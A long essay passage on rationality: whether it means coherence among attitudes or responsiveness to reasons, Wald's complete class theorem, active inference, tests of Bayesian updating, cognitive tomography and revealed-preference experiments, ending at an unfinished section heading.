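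Philosophers call this kind of rationality *substantive* and distinguish it from *structural* rationality, which is coherence among a person's attitudes. For example, someone is structurally irrational if she believes both that a shop is open and that it is shut, or if she intends to catch a train but doesn't intend to leave the house.

Kiesewetter and Lord try to explain structural irrationality as a by-product of ignoring reasons. Evidence can never adequately support both the belief that the shop is open and the belief that it is shut, so anyone who holds both has at least one unreasonable belief. If the same is true of every incoherent combination, there is no need for a separate requirement to be coherent.

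A combination of intentions and beliefs may be incoherent even if each part of it is reasonable. Suppose a man intends to go to the supermarket and knows that he has to get on his bike now to get there, but doesn't intend to get on it. He has good enough reasons to go and good enough reasons to stay at home. His intention to go and his belief about the bike are then reasonable, and so is not intending to get on the bike, since he could reasonably stay at home. Yet the three together are clearly incoherent. Kiesewetter replies that people who keep intentions they won't carry out are liable to waste resources, so there is a reason not to keep them. This reply is less convincing if the man changes his mind after ten seconds, when he has had no time to waste anything. Lord suggests that deciding to go can give the man a new reason to get on his bike.

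Fogal and Worsnip have a different objection, which applies even if every incoherent combination includes something unreasonable. Tom believes that he is Superman and that Superman can fly. When we learn that he also believes he can't fly, because he has tried several times and failed, we seem to discover a second mistake. But this belief is well supported, so the second mistake can't be a failure to follow the evidence. Tom's brother Tim also believes that he is Superman, but thinks he can fly. Tim has more unreasonable beliefs than Tom, but his beliefs fit together better. Someone who judges rationality only by the evidence has to say that Tim is less rational than Tom in every way.

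### The case for coherence

At the other extreme, Broome says that rationality is only coherence. Rational people have no contradictory beliefs, intend whatever they believe is necessary for their ends, and intend to do what they believe their reasons require. By this standard, the smoker and the man in the garage aren't necessarily irrational. Broome thinks their beliefs can be criticised, but that "irrational" is the wrong word for the problem. He also thinks philosophers invented the substantive sense of "rational".

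This claim about language is hard to accept, because people regularly call flat-earthers irrational without checking whether their beliefs contradict one another. Fogal and Worsnip also point out that Broome himself uses "irrational" in this way. In one example, he says there is nothing irrational about a woman's false belief because good but misleading evidence supports it.

Ralph Wedgwood suggests treating a failure to follow the evidence as a kind of incoherence. On his view, the man in the garage is incoherent because his belief that the glass contains gin clashes with his experience of smelling petrol. Fogal and Worsnip argue that this hides an important difference. Two women in August 2020 might both be 95% sure that Joe Biden will be the next president, when their evidence supports a lower figure. One has overestimated the strength of the evidence. The other agrees that the evidence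 doesn't support 95%, but is 95% sure anyway. Both have gone beyond their evidence, but only the second is incoherent, because her confidence conflicts with her own judgement of the evidence.

Coherence is also easier for an observer to judge than reasonableness. Suppose a student intends to go to medical school and believes that she must take the entrance exam to get in, but doesn't intend to take it. We can tell that something is wrong without knowing her grades, her finances or whether she would enjoy being a doctor, but we would need to know all of these to judge whether it is reasonable for her to want to go. An observer who has inferred someone's beliefs and goals from their behaviour may therefore be able to check whether they are coherent, but will often know too little to check whether they are reasonable.

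We could try to combine the standards by weighing the reasons that come from a person's beliefs against those that come from their experiences. In the garage, the man's belief and his strong wish for gin would favour drinking, and the smell would count against it. Fogal and Worsnip object that we want to say both that he would be irrational to drink, given the smell, and that he would be irrational to refuse while still believing that it was the gin he wanted. If we add up all the reasons to reach a single answer, we have to give up at least one of these criticisms.

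Fogal and Worsnip therefore keep both kinds of rationality and give a two-part verdict. The man's act fits his belief, but the belief is unreasonable, and the same is true of the smoker. By contrast, if a man knows that smoking is harmful, decides that he ought to stop and smokes anyway, his belief is reasonable but his act doesn't fit it.

The two parts don't have to conflict in the smoker's case, even though his evidence counts against smoking and his belief favours it. On what philosophers call the *wide-scope* view, coherence doesn't require him to smoke, but only forbids believing that he ought to smoke while not intending to. He can avoid this by giving up the belief, which his evidence also requires. Throwing away his cigarettes while still believing that they are good for him and that he ought to smoke them would improve his health but make him less coherent.

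### Is coherence worth having?

Kolodny (2005), in *Why be rational?*, argues that there is no general reason to be coherent. One of his arguments concerns *bootstrapping*, which means creating a reason for something merely by believing that one has such a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Ava, an environmentalist who believes that she ought to extinguish all human life. If coherence requires her to intend this, and there is always a reason to be coherent, then her terrible belief gives her a reason to intend it.

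Defenders of coherence can again reply that Ava may give up the belief instead. Kolodny doesn't think all requirements of rationality can be satisfied in either of these ways. Even if they can, Ava may be psychologically unable to give up her belief. Intending to kill everyone would then be her only way to become coherent, so a reason to be coherent still seems to give her a reason to intend it. Some philosophers deny that reasons carry over from ends to means in this way, and Michael Bratman argues that the reason to be coherent doesn't apply to people who can't change their attitudes.

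Kolodny also asks what reason there could be to be coherent. Coherence usually helps people achieve their goals, but in Ava's case that would hardly be good. People also don't normally treat coherence as a reason. A traveller believes that the train leaves at six because the timetable says so, not because the belief fits her others. Kolodny explains why coherence seems to matter with his *transparency account*, which holds that people who believe they have a strong reason to do something naturally feel pressure to do it. On this account, the pressure on Ava comes from the reasons she thinks she has.

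In *Rationality, Normativity, and Transparency*, Bridges argues that this account fails. One difficulty is that we also criticise Ava if she believes she ought to kill everyone but doesn't intend to, although we don't think she has any reason to do it. The pressure she feels can't explain our criticism. Other philosophers have tried to answer Kolodny by finding something valuable that depends on coherence. Bratman suggests that people need coherence to govern their own lives. Carl Mildenberger suggests that they need it for others to understand them, which is plausible to anyone who tries to infer beliefs and goals from behaviour. But a person with one pair of inconsistent beliefs about a shop can still be easy to understand, so the need to be understood may not give people a reason to avoid every incoherence.

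Worsnip defends the importance of coherence in *Fitting Things Together*, which a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes as a response to this trend. Kiesewetter and Lord can largely avoid Kolodny's challenge, because on their view being rational consists in responding to one's reasons, and nobody needs a further reason to do that. Kiesewetter and Worsnip, who disagree on these questions, conclude in their joint Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that every position still faces serious difficulties.

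The two-part verdict doesn't depend on the outcome of this dispute. Incoherence can be a useful warning even if there is nothing wrong with it in itself. A woman who notices that she believes the shop is both open and shut knows that one of her beliefs is false, while a smoker whose beliefs are coherent gets no such warning.

### What Savage, Hume and Simon would say

Economists tend to use a coherence standard. Savage's theory, which Titelbaum introduces in *Decision Theory*, requires people's beliefs to behave like probabilities. If a woman thinks the chance of rain is 25%, she has to think the chance of a dry day is 75%, and she can't think rain with wind is more likely than rain. In the usual extension of the theory, she also has to change her beliefs by Bayes' rule when she learns something new. But she can start with almost any probabilities, wherever they came from.

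Suppose the smoker starts out 99.9% sure that smoking protects his health. He then reads a study whose results he considers 20 times as likely if smoking is harmful as if it is protective. The odds that smoking protects him fall from 999 to 1 to about 50 to 1, so he should still be 98% sure and may carry on smoking. After three independent studies of this kind, he should be only 11% sure. Coherence can therefore require people to change their minds eventually, provided they accept what the evidence would mean. If the smoker had always believed that doctors would publish such results whether or not smoking was harmful, the studies would not change his belief, and he would still satisfy Savage's axioms.

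According to Smith, David Hume thought that when we call an action or desire irrational, we are only criticising the beliefs behind it. Hume wrote that it would not be contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger. He would therefore have agreed with Parfit that the smoker's mistake lies in his belief. But unlike Hume, Parfit thought that some desires are irrational even when the person has no mistaken beliefs.

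The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon distinguished the outcome of a choice from the procedure that led to it. He called a choice substantively rational if it was a good way to achieve the person's goals in the circumstances, and procedurally rational if it came from suitable deliberation. (The philosophers use "substantive" differently.) If Dr Jill prescribes drug B because of her dream and John recovers, the outcome is the best possible but her procedure is terrible. If she weighs the risks and prescribes A, her procedure is good, although B would have been better for John.

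Simon's distinction also shows a weakness in the evidence-relative standard. A smoker who throws away every leaflet about smoking without reading it may have very little evidence that smoking is harmful, so his belief that it is harmless might fit the evidence he has. The fault is in how he came to have so little. Not everyone has to read every leaflet, though, and under resource rationality, whether someone should have found out more depends on whether it would have been worth the effort.

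### Washing that never seems to be enough

People with obsessive-compulsive disorder may wash their hands repeatedly when one wash would be enough. In *Beliefs, compulsive behavior and reduced confidence in control*, Rigoux, Stephan and Petzschner (2024) used simulations to find out what false beliefs could produce this behaviour. Their simulated agents are cooking dinner for guests. At each step, an agent can cook, wash its hands or check whether they are clean. Cooking with dirty hands makes the guests ill, while washing and checking take a little effort. The agent can't directly see whether its hands are clean, and checking is unreliable.

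As in inverse rational control, each agent follows the best decision rule for the world it believes it is in. Rigoux and colleagues compared 5,000 agents that washed or checked repeatedly with 5,000 that did not. On average, the compulsive agents underestimated the chance that a wash would work by 37 percentage points, and the others by about 4. No other belief differed significantly between the groups. The compulsive agents also tended to exaggerate how bad it would be if the guests fell ill, but this difference was not quite significant (p = 0.064).

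Rigoux and colleagues then changed one belief at a time. Nearly all the agents that underestimated the effectiveness of washing by more than 80 percentage points became compulsive. Agents that only exaggerated the danger sometimes repeated an action, but only once or twice.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a wash cleans dirty hands 90% of the time, but a woman believes it works only 30% of the time. Her hands are dirty, and she won't cook until she is at least 87% sure they are clean, which is about how sure the compulsive agents were, on average, when they cooked. She thinks the chance that her hands are clean is 30% after one wash, 51% after two and 83% after five. She starts to cook after six washes, when it reaches 88%. Someone with the right belief would be 90% sure after one wash. Even if this person was terrified of making the guests ill and wanted to be 99% sure, two washes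 would be enough.

By the fact-relative standard, the woman should have stopped as soon as her hands were clean, which was probably after the first wash. By the belief-relative standard, she was right to wash six times, provided she really has this belief. Neither Broome nor Savage could find anything irrational in her behaviour. Hume and Parfit would say that any fault lies in her belief about washing.

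We can't apply the evidence-relative standard until we know why she believes that washing rarely works. The simulation doesn't help, because Rigoux and colleagues gave each agent fixed beliefs rather than modelling how people acquire them. Suppose the woman has cooked 50 dinners this way, starting with dirty hands each time, and no guest has ever been ill. This record is about 500 times as likely if a wash works 90% of the time as if it works 30% of the time. Unless she had an extremely good reason for her original belief, it is now unreasonable. Kiesewetter and Lord would say the same of the extra washing, and Fogal and Worsnip would add that the washing still fits her belief.

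But the woman's caution makes it harder for her to discover her mistake. She expects her guests to be well 88% of the time after six washes, so a successful dinner is only weak evidence that she is wrong. A successful dinner after a single wash would be three times as likely if she were wrong about washing as if she were right, and would be about as strong evidence as nine successful dinners after six washes. But she believes that washing only once would carry a 70% chance of making her guests ill, so it makes sense for her to avoid the experiment that would correct her belief. After only a few dinners, she might be mistaken but still coherent and not very unreasonable.

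This also affects how to help her. If someone only persuades her to wash less, she will cook believing that she is probably poisoning her guests. It would be better to show her that washing works. Rigoux and colleagues suggest that therapy for some patients could focus on beliefs about control.

Real patients may differ from the simulated agents. Many people with the disorder recognise that their washing is excessive. If a woman believes that one wash was enough and that she ought to stop, but washes five more times, her behaviour fits neither her evidence nor her beliefs, so Broome would call her irrational too. According to another influential theory, compulsions are habits, and the worries that seem to explain them are rationalisations people make afterwards. Rigoux and colleagues' simulations show that distrust of washing would be enough to cause compulsive washing, but not that it does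 so in patients.

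## Can any behaviour be made to look rational?

The woman who washes her hands six times is acting rationally relative to her belief that washing seldom works. But if she never mentions this belief, an observer may attribute it to her only because it would explain the washing. Observers could do the same for almost any act. They could say that a man who walks into traffic believes cars can't hurt him, or that a woman who burns her savings believes the money is cursed. If observers can choose whatever beliefs fit the act, they could call everyone rational relative to their beliefs.

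A theorem in statistics shows exactly which behaviour this would still exclude if the observer could choose only the person's prior probabilities.

### Wald's theorem

Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, studied rules for making decisions from data. The person doesn't know the true state θ, such as whether it will rain, but sees a signal *x*, such as dark clouds, and knows how likely each signal is in each state. A decision rule δ gives an action for every signal. Its *risk* in a state is the loss it leads to on average in that state:

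R(θ, δ) = Σ P(x | θ) L(θ, δ(x))

One rule *dominates* another if its risk is no higher in any state and is lower in at least one. A rule is *admissible* if no other rule dominates it. A rule is a *Bayes rule* for a prior *p* if it minimises the average risk, Σ *p*(θ) *R*(θ, δ).

Wald proved the *complete class theorem*: under weak conditions, for every rule that is not a Bayes rule for any prior, some Bayes rule has no higher risk in any state. The result is simplest when there are finitely many states, signals and actions, and the person may choose between rules at random. Every admissible rule is then a Bayes rule for some prior, and every rule that is not a Bayes rule is dominated by one that is.

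In the umbrella example, carrying the umbrella is a loss of 1 and getting wet is a loss of 5. Dark clouds appear on 80% of rainy days and 30% of dry ones. There are four rules that don't involve chance.

| Rule | Risk if it rains | Risk if it stays dry | Best when the prior chance of rain is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never carry | 5 | 0 | below 9% |
| Carry if the clouds are dark | 1.8 | 0.3 | 9% to 47% |
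| Always carry | 1 | 1 | above 47% |
| Carry unless the clouds are dark | 4.2 | 0.7 | never |

For example, someone who follows the second rule carries the umbrella on 80% of rainy days and gets wet on the other 20%, so the risk if it rains is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8. The second rule dominates the fourth, so the fourth is not the best rule for any prior. The second rule also dominates tossing a coin every morning, which has a risk of 3 if it rains and 0.5 if it doesn't.

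A graph shows why the theorem holds. Each rule is a point whose coordinates are its risk on rainy days and its risk on dry days. Choosing at random between two rules gives the points on the line between them, so all the rules form a shape without dents. The admissible rules lie along its lower left edge. One can draw a straight line through any point on that edge so that the whole shape lies on or above the line, and the slope of the line gives the odds of rain for which the rule at that point is best.

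Conversely, a Bayes rule is guaranteed to be admissible if its prior gives every state some probability. Otherwise, it may be inadmissible. For example, a man who is certain that it will stay dry may not care whether he wears suede shoes or leather ones. Wearing suede is then a Bayes rule for him, although leather would be just as good on dry days and better on wet ones.

### What the theorem leaves open

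Wald's theorem takes the losses and the reliability of the signals as given. An observer who can also change the assumptions about these can make the fourth rule look rational. Perhaps the woman believes that dark clouds are a sign of dry weather, or perhaps she doesn't care what happens, in which case every rule is equally good.

Researchers often quote the theorem without its conditions. According to *The Active Inference Model of Coherence Therapy*, any behaviour is optimal under some prior belief. That is true if "prior belief" includes beliefs about what the signals mean, but false for priors in Wald's sense. *What is value* states the theorem for admissible rules only, and adds that different combinations of priors and costs can lead to the same decisions, as with Ann and Beth.

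The theorem also doesn't show that anyone calculates anything. A woman who takes her umbrella on dark mornings because her mother always did is following the best rule for a prior between 9% and 47%, even if she has never thought about the chance of rain. *Canonical neural networks perform active inference* uses the theorem to argue that a certain class of neural networks can be viewed as inferring the causes of their inputs. This mathematical equivalence would hold even if nothing in the network resembled a belief.

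A rule can be admissible even if the prior that would justify it is unreasonable. A man who carries an umbrella every day in the Sahara is following an admissible rule, because he would be right to carry it if rain were likely enough. He is still irrational by the evidence-relative standard.

The theorem is about whole rules. An observer who sees the woman carry her umbrella on one bright morning can't tell whether she is following the fourth rule or always carries it. The observer can exclude her behaviour only after also seeing her leave it at home when the clouds are dark.

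### Active inference

The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues have built a general theory of the brain, *active inference*, in which all behaviour follows from beliefs. An agent has a model of what causes its observations. The *surprise* of an observation is −log *P*(observation | model), which is large when the model gives the observation a low probability. Exact surprise is usually too hard to calculate, so the theory uses a quantity called *free energy*:

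free energy = surprise + distance between the agent's beliefs and those Bayes' rule would give

The distance is never negative, so free energy is never less than surprise. The agent can lower free energy by improving its beliefs, which is perception, or by acting to make its observations less surprising.

An agent that avoided surprise in the everyday sense might stay in a dark room forever. But in this theory, its model includes a belief that it will reach the outcomes it wants. Friston, Schwartenbeck and colleagues (2013), in *The anatomy of choice*, assume that it chooses plans whose likely outcomes are as close as possible to these expected ones. This amounts to maximising

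E[ log P(outcome | goals) ] + entropy of the outcomes

The first part acts as expected utility. If a woman's goals give a probability of 99% to arriving dry and 1% to arriving wet, arriving dry is worth log(99), or about 4.6 units, more to her than arriving wet. The second part favours plans that leave more outcomes open.

In ordinary speech, we can say that a woman wants to stay dry but fully expects to get soaked. Active inference has to describe both the want and the expectation as beliefs, one that she should end up dry and one about the weather. Treating goals as beliefs gives observers even more freedom to choose beliefs that fit a person's behaviour.

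Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2015) apply the theory to addiction in *Optimal inference with suboptimal models*. They distinguish faulty inference from a faulty model, and argue that patients may reason perfectly well from a bad model. They cite the complete class theorem to support the claim that "broken" inference can always be described as good inference from unusual priors.

Their example is a game in which a player receives a small offer, between 9 and 35 pence, and can accept it or wait for an offer of 80 pence. While the player waits, the small offer may disappear. Suppose the small offer is 30 pence, and on each turn there is a 20% chance that it disappears and a 10% chance that the large offer replaces it. If the game continues until one of these happens, a player who keeps waiting gets 80 pence a third of the time, or about 27 pence on average, so accepting is better.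 But a player who thinks the chance of losing the small offer is only 10% expects an average of 40 pence from waiting, so she waits.

In the real game, the offer became more likely to disappear and less likely to improve as time went on. Schwartenbeck and colleagues simulated 256 games for each of several sets of beliefs. Agents that underestimated the risk of losing the small offer waited too long, as an overconfident gambler might. Agents with low *precision*, meaning little confidence that their plan would work, accepted early and at more varied times. Agents that exaggerated the risk also accepted early. An observer who noted only how far an agent was from the best strategy could not tell whether it lacked confidence in its plan or exaggerated the risk.

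Schwartenbeck and colleagues predicted that people with addictions would combine low precision with an underestimate of the risk, but their paper contains no patient data to test this. In an earlier experiment with the same game, volunteers with higher estimated precision waited longer, but the researchers had estimated precision partly from those waiting times. Changes in estimated precision were also related to activity in a part of the midbrain that uses dopamine, which is more informative because the brain scans were a separate measurement.

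Supporters of active inference also recognise that it can explain too much. *Bayesian inferences about the self (and others)*, a review of this kind of work, accepts that any behaviour can be explained as optimal inference under some set of priors and utilities. It also maintains that inference itself sometimes breaks down, probably in dementia and drug-induced psychosis. If both claims are true, a good fit between a patient's behaviour and some unusual prior can't show that the patient's reasoning is intact.

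### Just-so stories

In 2012, the psychologists Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis made a similar complaint about Bayesian psychology as a whole, accusing its practitioners of telling just-so stories. They argued that researchers can choose the priors, the reliability of the signals and the costs after seeing the results, and seldom check whether a simpler theory without Bayes' rule would do as well. A year earlier, Matt Jones and Bradley Love had argued that many Bayesian models explain too little about how the mind works. They thought that a model that derives behaviour only from the structure of the environment leaves out most of what psychologists want to know.

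The size-weight illusion shows why people worry that any behaviour can be made to look rational. When people lift two objects of equal weight but different sizes, the smaller one usually feels heavier. Larger things tend to weigh more, so the larger object should feel heavier to someone who combines that prior with the sensation of lifting. The illusion therefore seems to be evidence against Bayesian perception, but a researcher can explain it with a more complicated prior, such as one about how density varies with size. That explanation may be correct, but the illusion doesn't test it if the researcher chose the prior to fit the illusion.

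Thomas Griffiths and colleagues replied that Bowers and Davis had misunderstood what the models are for. Bayesian modelling is a framework for stating hypotheses about what people assume, and researchers can use it without claiming that people are optimal. An experiment can refute a particular model with a particular prior, even if none could refute the framework. They also complained that Bowers and Davis had not compared the framework with a specific alternative.

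This is a fair defence of the framework, since most scientific frameworks can survive the failure of individual models. But it weakens the case for concluding that people are rational. If a good Bayesian model always exists, finding one is no evidence of rationality unless the researcher has an independent reason to accept its prior.

### When can a change of mind fail to be Bayesian?

Even asking people directly for their beliefs doesn't remove the difficulty. Shmaya and Yariv (2016), in *Experiments on Decisions under Uncertainty*, point out that every experiment on belief updating jointly tests whether people use Bayes' rule and how they understand the experiment. They show that if their understanding is unrestricted, "anything goes". Apparent overconfidence and a stubborn refusal to change one's mind can both be correct updating by someone who understands the experiment differently from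 the researcher.

Suppose a student in the bingo task starts with even odds on the two cages. Balls marked N make up two thirds of cage A and half of cage B. An experimenter reads from a prepared sheet that an N has come up, and the student lowers her probability of cage A to 33%. This looks like a mistake, but she may suspect that the experimenter selects which draws to report. If she thinks he was certain to report an N if the cage was B, but had only a 50% chance of reporting one if it was A, then 33% is correct.

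If she instead watches someone draw a ball at random from the chosen cage, far fewer such theories are plausible. She should raise her probability to 57%, and it is hard to think of an interpretation that would justify lowering it. Shmaya and Yariv suggest that experimenters generate the information during the experiment, because people's answers can then contradict Bayes' rule.

In *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism*, Molavi (2021) works out what remains testable under different assumptions about what people expected to see. He assumes that an analyst can observe the beliefs of a very large group without error, before and after they receive information, and that everyone in the group starts with the same beliefs and interprets signals in the same way. These assumptions all make it easier to detect violations of Bayes' rule.

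Suppose everyone in the group starts by giving cage A a 50% chance. The table shows whether each of three patterns of later beliefs is consistent with Bayes' rule. In each pattern, half the group ends at one figure and half at the other.

| What people may expect | What Bayes' rule then requires | 10% and 90% | 30% and 90% | 60% and 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signals at their true frequencies | The average belief stays at 50% | Yes | No | No |
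| The signals that occur, at any frequencies | Some beliefs rise and others fall, or none change | Yes | Yes | No |
| Other signals too | Nobody comes to believe what they had ruled out | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The second row is the condition that Molavi attributes to Shmaya and Yariv. The third is his own result for problems with finitely many states. Everyone in the last column became more confident in cage A. They could still have expected to learn something unbiased, because each may have thought there was a 38% chance of a signal that would have lowered their belief to 10%. None of them received that signal.

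Molavi concludes that almost any way of updating beliefs looks the same as Bayes' rule applied with mistaken beliefs about the signals. He doubts that anyone can test Bayes' rule with data from outside the laboratory, where researchers rarely know what people expected to see. One remedy he mentions, studied by Bohren and Hauser, is to ask people to forecast their own later beliefs. Someone who gives cage A a 50% chance but expects to give it 75% on average after the next draw contradicts herself, no matter how she understands the experiment.

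### Does having beliefs already require being rational?

Some philosophers think that observers can't help finding people mostly rational. Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter who has to learn a speaker's language and beliefs together. If the speaker says a certain word whenever it rains, she will take it to mean rain. This assumes that he has noticed the rain and is trying to speak truly. Without an assumption of this kind, known as a *principle of charity*, she could match any words with any beliefs. Davidson concluded that creatures whose attitudes made no sense at all would have no beliefs or desires, and so could not be irrational. Dennett's account of belief, which also treats people as mostly rational, leads to a similar conclusion.

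A charitable interpreter can't make every act look rational, because she has to make sense of everything a person says and does, and so can't invent a separate belief for each occasion. Suppose the man who walks into traffic also holds his daughter's hand at every crossing. A belief that cars are harmless would explain why he walked into traffic, but it would make the hand-holding hard to explain. It may be more charitable overall to say that he was careless.

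The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen went further in 1981 and argued that experiments could never show that ordinary adults lack the ability to reason correctly. He thought the standards for good reasoning ultimately come from people's own considered intuitions about particular cases. A theory of how people are able to reason has to rest on the same intuitions, so it can't conflict with those standards. He concluded that when people give wrong answers, they must be tired, distracted or misled by the question, just as fluent speakers sometimes make grammatical mistakes.

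Edward Stein objected to settling a question about human psychology this way, without looking at the evidence. Charity is a sensible starting point, but an interpreter should give it up in any case where a mistaken rule explains someone's behaviour better than a sound one. He also thought Cohen moved too quickly from intuitions to standards for reasoning. When people work out how they ought to reason, they can draw on logic and probability theory as well as their first reactions, and may end up with principles that many of them don't follow.

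The bingo task makes Stein's point clearer. A student who ignores the prior in every round is following a rule, not making occasional slips, and she might reject that rule herself if someone worked through an example with her. To defend her, Cohen would have to say she had misunderstood the question, which is the kind of claim Shmaya and Yariv's better experiments are meant to check.

### One set of beliefs for several tasks

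Refusing to invent a new belief for each occasion also gives the interpreter a scientific test. Suppose the woman with the umbrella carries it every day, so her prior chance of rain must be at least 47%. She then loses it and has only a heavy one, which causes 3 units of annoyance. If her prior is 50%, she should now take an umbrella only when the clouds are dark. If she still takes one every day, her prior must be at least 84%, assuming that she plans well and the losses are right. But if she never takes the heavy umbrella, her prior must be below 36%. No single prior fits both this and her old behaviour, although each is rational under some prior.

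Researchers can therefore estimate a person's beliefs in one task and use them to predict what the same person will do in another. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2013) did this with faces in *Cognitive Tomography Reveals Complex, Task-Independent Mental Representations*. The term *tomography* comes from medical scanning, in which a computer reconstructs the inside of a body from many simple measurements. The researchers used people's choices between faces as their measurements, and from these they tried to reconstruct what kinds of faces each person expected to see.

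Houlsby and colleagues described each face by two numbers, which measure the two main ways face shape varies in a large sample of scans. A person's expectations are then like a map that is higher where they think faces are more common. Ten people did two tasks. In the first, they chose the more familiar of two faces. In the second, they chose the odd one out of three.

The researchers assumed that in the familiarity task, a person compares the height of the map at the two faces and usually chooses the face where it is higher. In the odd-one-out task, they assumed, a person considers which two of the three faces could be the same face seen imperfectly. Suppose a woman has met many people with long faces and few with round ones. She will probably take two slightly different long faces for two people, because she expects to meet many different people with long faces, but she may take two slightly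 different round faces for one person. If she sees three equally different faces, two in a crowded part of her map and one in an empty part, she will tend to choose one of the first two as the odd one out. The three faces were equally different in 90% of the trials, so people couldn't use similarity to choose between them.

Houlsby and colleagues used Bayes' rule to infer each person's map from their choices, much as Ramachandran and Amir did with rewards. Houlsby's team allowed for people seeing faces imperfectly and sometimes choosing carelessly, and estimated the map separately from each task.

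The maps were complicated, often with several peaks, and differed greatly between people. Everyone had seen faces from the same set in the experiment, so the differences probably came from their lives outside it. But the two maps from the same person were more alike than maps from different people. This was very clear when measured against the differences between people in the familiarity task (p = 0.00005), but only just significant against those in the odd-one-out task (p = 0.047).

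Some people's two maps still looked rather different. The researchers had repeated some of the trials, and people gave the same answer the second time on 76% of repeated familiarity trials and 62% of repeated odd-one-out trials. The two maps were also more alike for people who answered more consistently, with a correlation of 0.69. This suggests that much of the difference came from erratic answers rather than real changes in what people expected.

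The maps predicted people's choices about new faces better than chance, both in the task that produced them and in the other task. For the odd-one-out task, the researchers found no difference in accuracy between the familiarity map's predictions and those of the task's own map (p = 0.84). With only ten people, they could have missed a small difference.

Houlsby and colleagues also tested three simpler explanations. The first was that people used familiarity in both tasks, choosing either the most or the least familiar face as the odd one out. Both versions predicted worse than the original model, and sometimes hardly better than chance. The second was that the details of the maps were accidental. Replacing each map with a smooth hill that had the same centre and spread made predictions worse in both tasks. The third was that people had no map, only habits that linked particular faces to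 particular answers. To test this, the researchers trained a standard machine-learning method directly on each person's choices. It did worse than the maps in the familiarity task and somewhat worse in the odd-one-out task, though the second difference was not significant (p = 0.076). It couldn't make predictions from one task to the other, because it had learned only which answers went with which faces.

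This evidence is much harder to dismiss as a just-so story, because we would have no reason to expect a map that only fitted the quirks of one task to work in the other. It shows that people carry something stable from task to task, but not that their expectations are accurate, since nobody compared the maps with the faces these people had actually met. Other rules that used the same maps might also have predicted the choices.

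Later studies have applied the idea more widely. *Modelling Face Memory Reveals Task-generalizable Representations* describes models of how 14 people remembered the faces of four colleagues. In *Computational reconstruction of mental representations using human behavior*, Caplette and Turk-Browne (2024) asked people what they saw in images made of random visual features. From the answers, the researchers inferred how people pictured many concepts, and could then predict people's behaviour with new images and in a new task.

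An observer could test the explanation of the woman's hand washing in the same way. If she believes that washing seldom works, she should also refuse dinner at the house of a friend who washes only once. If she eats there happily, the observer could say that she distrusts only her own washing. If so, she should be content to let the friend wash her hands for her. But if the observer has to add an exception after every observation, the belief no longer explains her behaviour.

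## What do tests of real people show?

An observer who can't keep adding exceptions has a chance of catching people being irrational. How many kinds of irrationality he can catch depends on how much he will assume about their beliefs. One of the economists' tests uses only prices and purchases, so it assumes nothing about beliefs.

### Shopping that no preferences explain

Suppose coffee costs £2 a packet and tea costs £1, and a woman spends £8 on four packets of coffee. The next week the prices are swapped, and she spends £8 on four packets of tea. In the first week she could have bought four packets of tea for £4, with £4 left over, so she seems to prefer four packets of coffee to four of tea. In the second week she could have bought four packets of coffee for £4, but she chose the tea. If her tastes stayed the same and she always likes having more, no utility function explains both purchases.

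More generally, let *p*ᵢ be the prices on one occasion and *x*ᵢ what the person bought. Economists say that she *directly revealed a preference* for *x*ᵢ over another bundle *x*ⱼ if she could have afforded *x*ⱼ at the time:

pᵢ · xᵢ ≥ pᵢ · xⱼ

The dot means multiplying each price by the matching quantity and adding the results. Preferences can also form a chain, such as coffee over cocoa and cocoa over tea. Her purchases satisfy the *Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference* if, whenever they reveal a preference for *x*ᵢ over *x*ⱼ, directly or through a chain, she never buys *x*ⱼ when *x*ᵢ is strictly cheaper. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if a finite list of purchases satisfies this condition, some utility function explains them all.

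Nearly everyone slips occasionally, so Afriat later proposed an index of how badly someone fails. It shrinks every budget by the same factor *e*, and counts a preference only if

e × (pᵢ · xᵢ) ≥ pᵢ · xⱼ

The index is the largest *e*, up to 1, at which the contradictions disappear. With *e* at 0.9, the woman's budget is £7.20, still more than the £4 the other bundle cost. The contradiction remains until *e* falls to 0.5, so her index is 0.5. Roughly, her choices are consistent only if we ignore any saving of less than half her money.

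She may still have had good reasons, such as a visit from her tea-drinking mother in the second week or a belief that a high price is a sign of quality. An experiment can exclude most such explanations. Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, tested 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each person made 25 choices online, each time dividing points between two accounts. A point in one account usually cost more than a point in the other. At the end, the computer picked one of the 25 choices and, with equal chances, one of the two accounts, and paid the person 25 cents for each point in that account.

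The average index was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12% on average to remove a person's contradictions. Younger people scored 5.1 percentage points higher than older people, and people with high incomes scored 3.3 points higher than people with low incomes. The differences by education and sex were about half the difference by age. In an earlier laboratory experiment, students and staff at Berkeley averaged 0.954, even though they each made 50 choices and had more chances to contradict themselves.

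A high score doesn't show that someone thought hard. A man who always puts equal numbers of points in both accounts scores 1, and so does a man who always puts everything in the first account. Equal division could be extreme caution, but always choosing the first account is hard to defend. When points in that account cost twice as much as points in the second, he has a 50% chance of winning four points, and putting everything in the second account would have given him the same chance of winning eight.

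To catch this, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of every choice, with the two accounts swapped. If someone buys four points in the first account when its price is 2 and the other price is 1, the mirror image is buying four points in the second account when the prices are reversed. These two choices contradict each other in the same way as the coffee and tea choices. With the mirror images included, the average index fell to 0.733. But this stricter version assumes that people think the computer is equally likely to pick either account. Someone who is convinced that it picks the first account more often has a good reason to put everything there.

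Choi and colleagues also found that households had 15 to 19% more wealth when the person most involved in their finances had an index one standard deviation higher, after allowing for income, education, age and family circumstances. The main estimate, from 517 households, was 18% (p = 0.017), and adjusting for income in earlier years hardly changed it. This makes it less likely that the index measures only skill with an unfamiliar computer game. It doesn't show that becoming more consistent would make anyone richer, since a calmer home life, for example, might help people both to save and to concentrate.

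The standard here is a very undemanding kind of coherence because it applies only to preferences, so a man who spent all his money on petrol to drink with tonic would meet it.

### Minds that change too often

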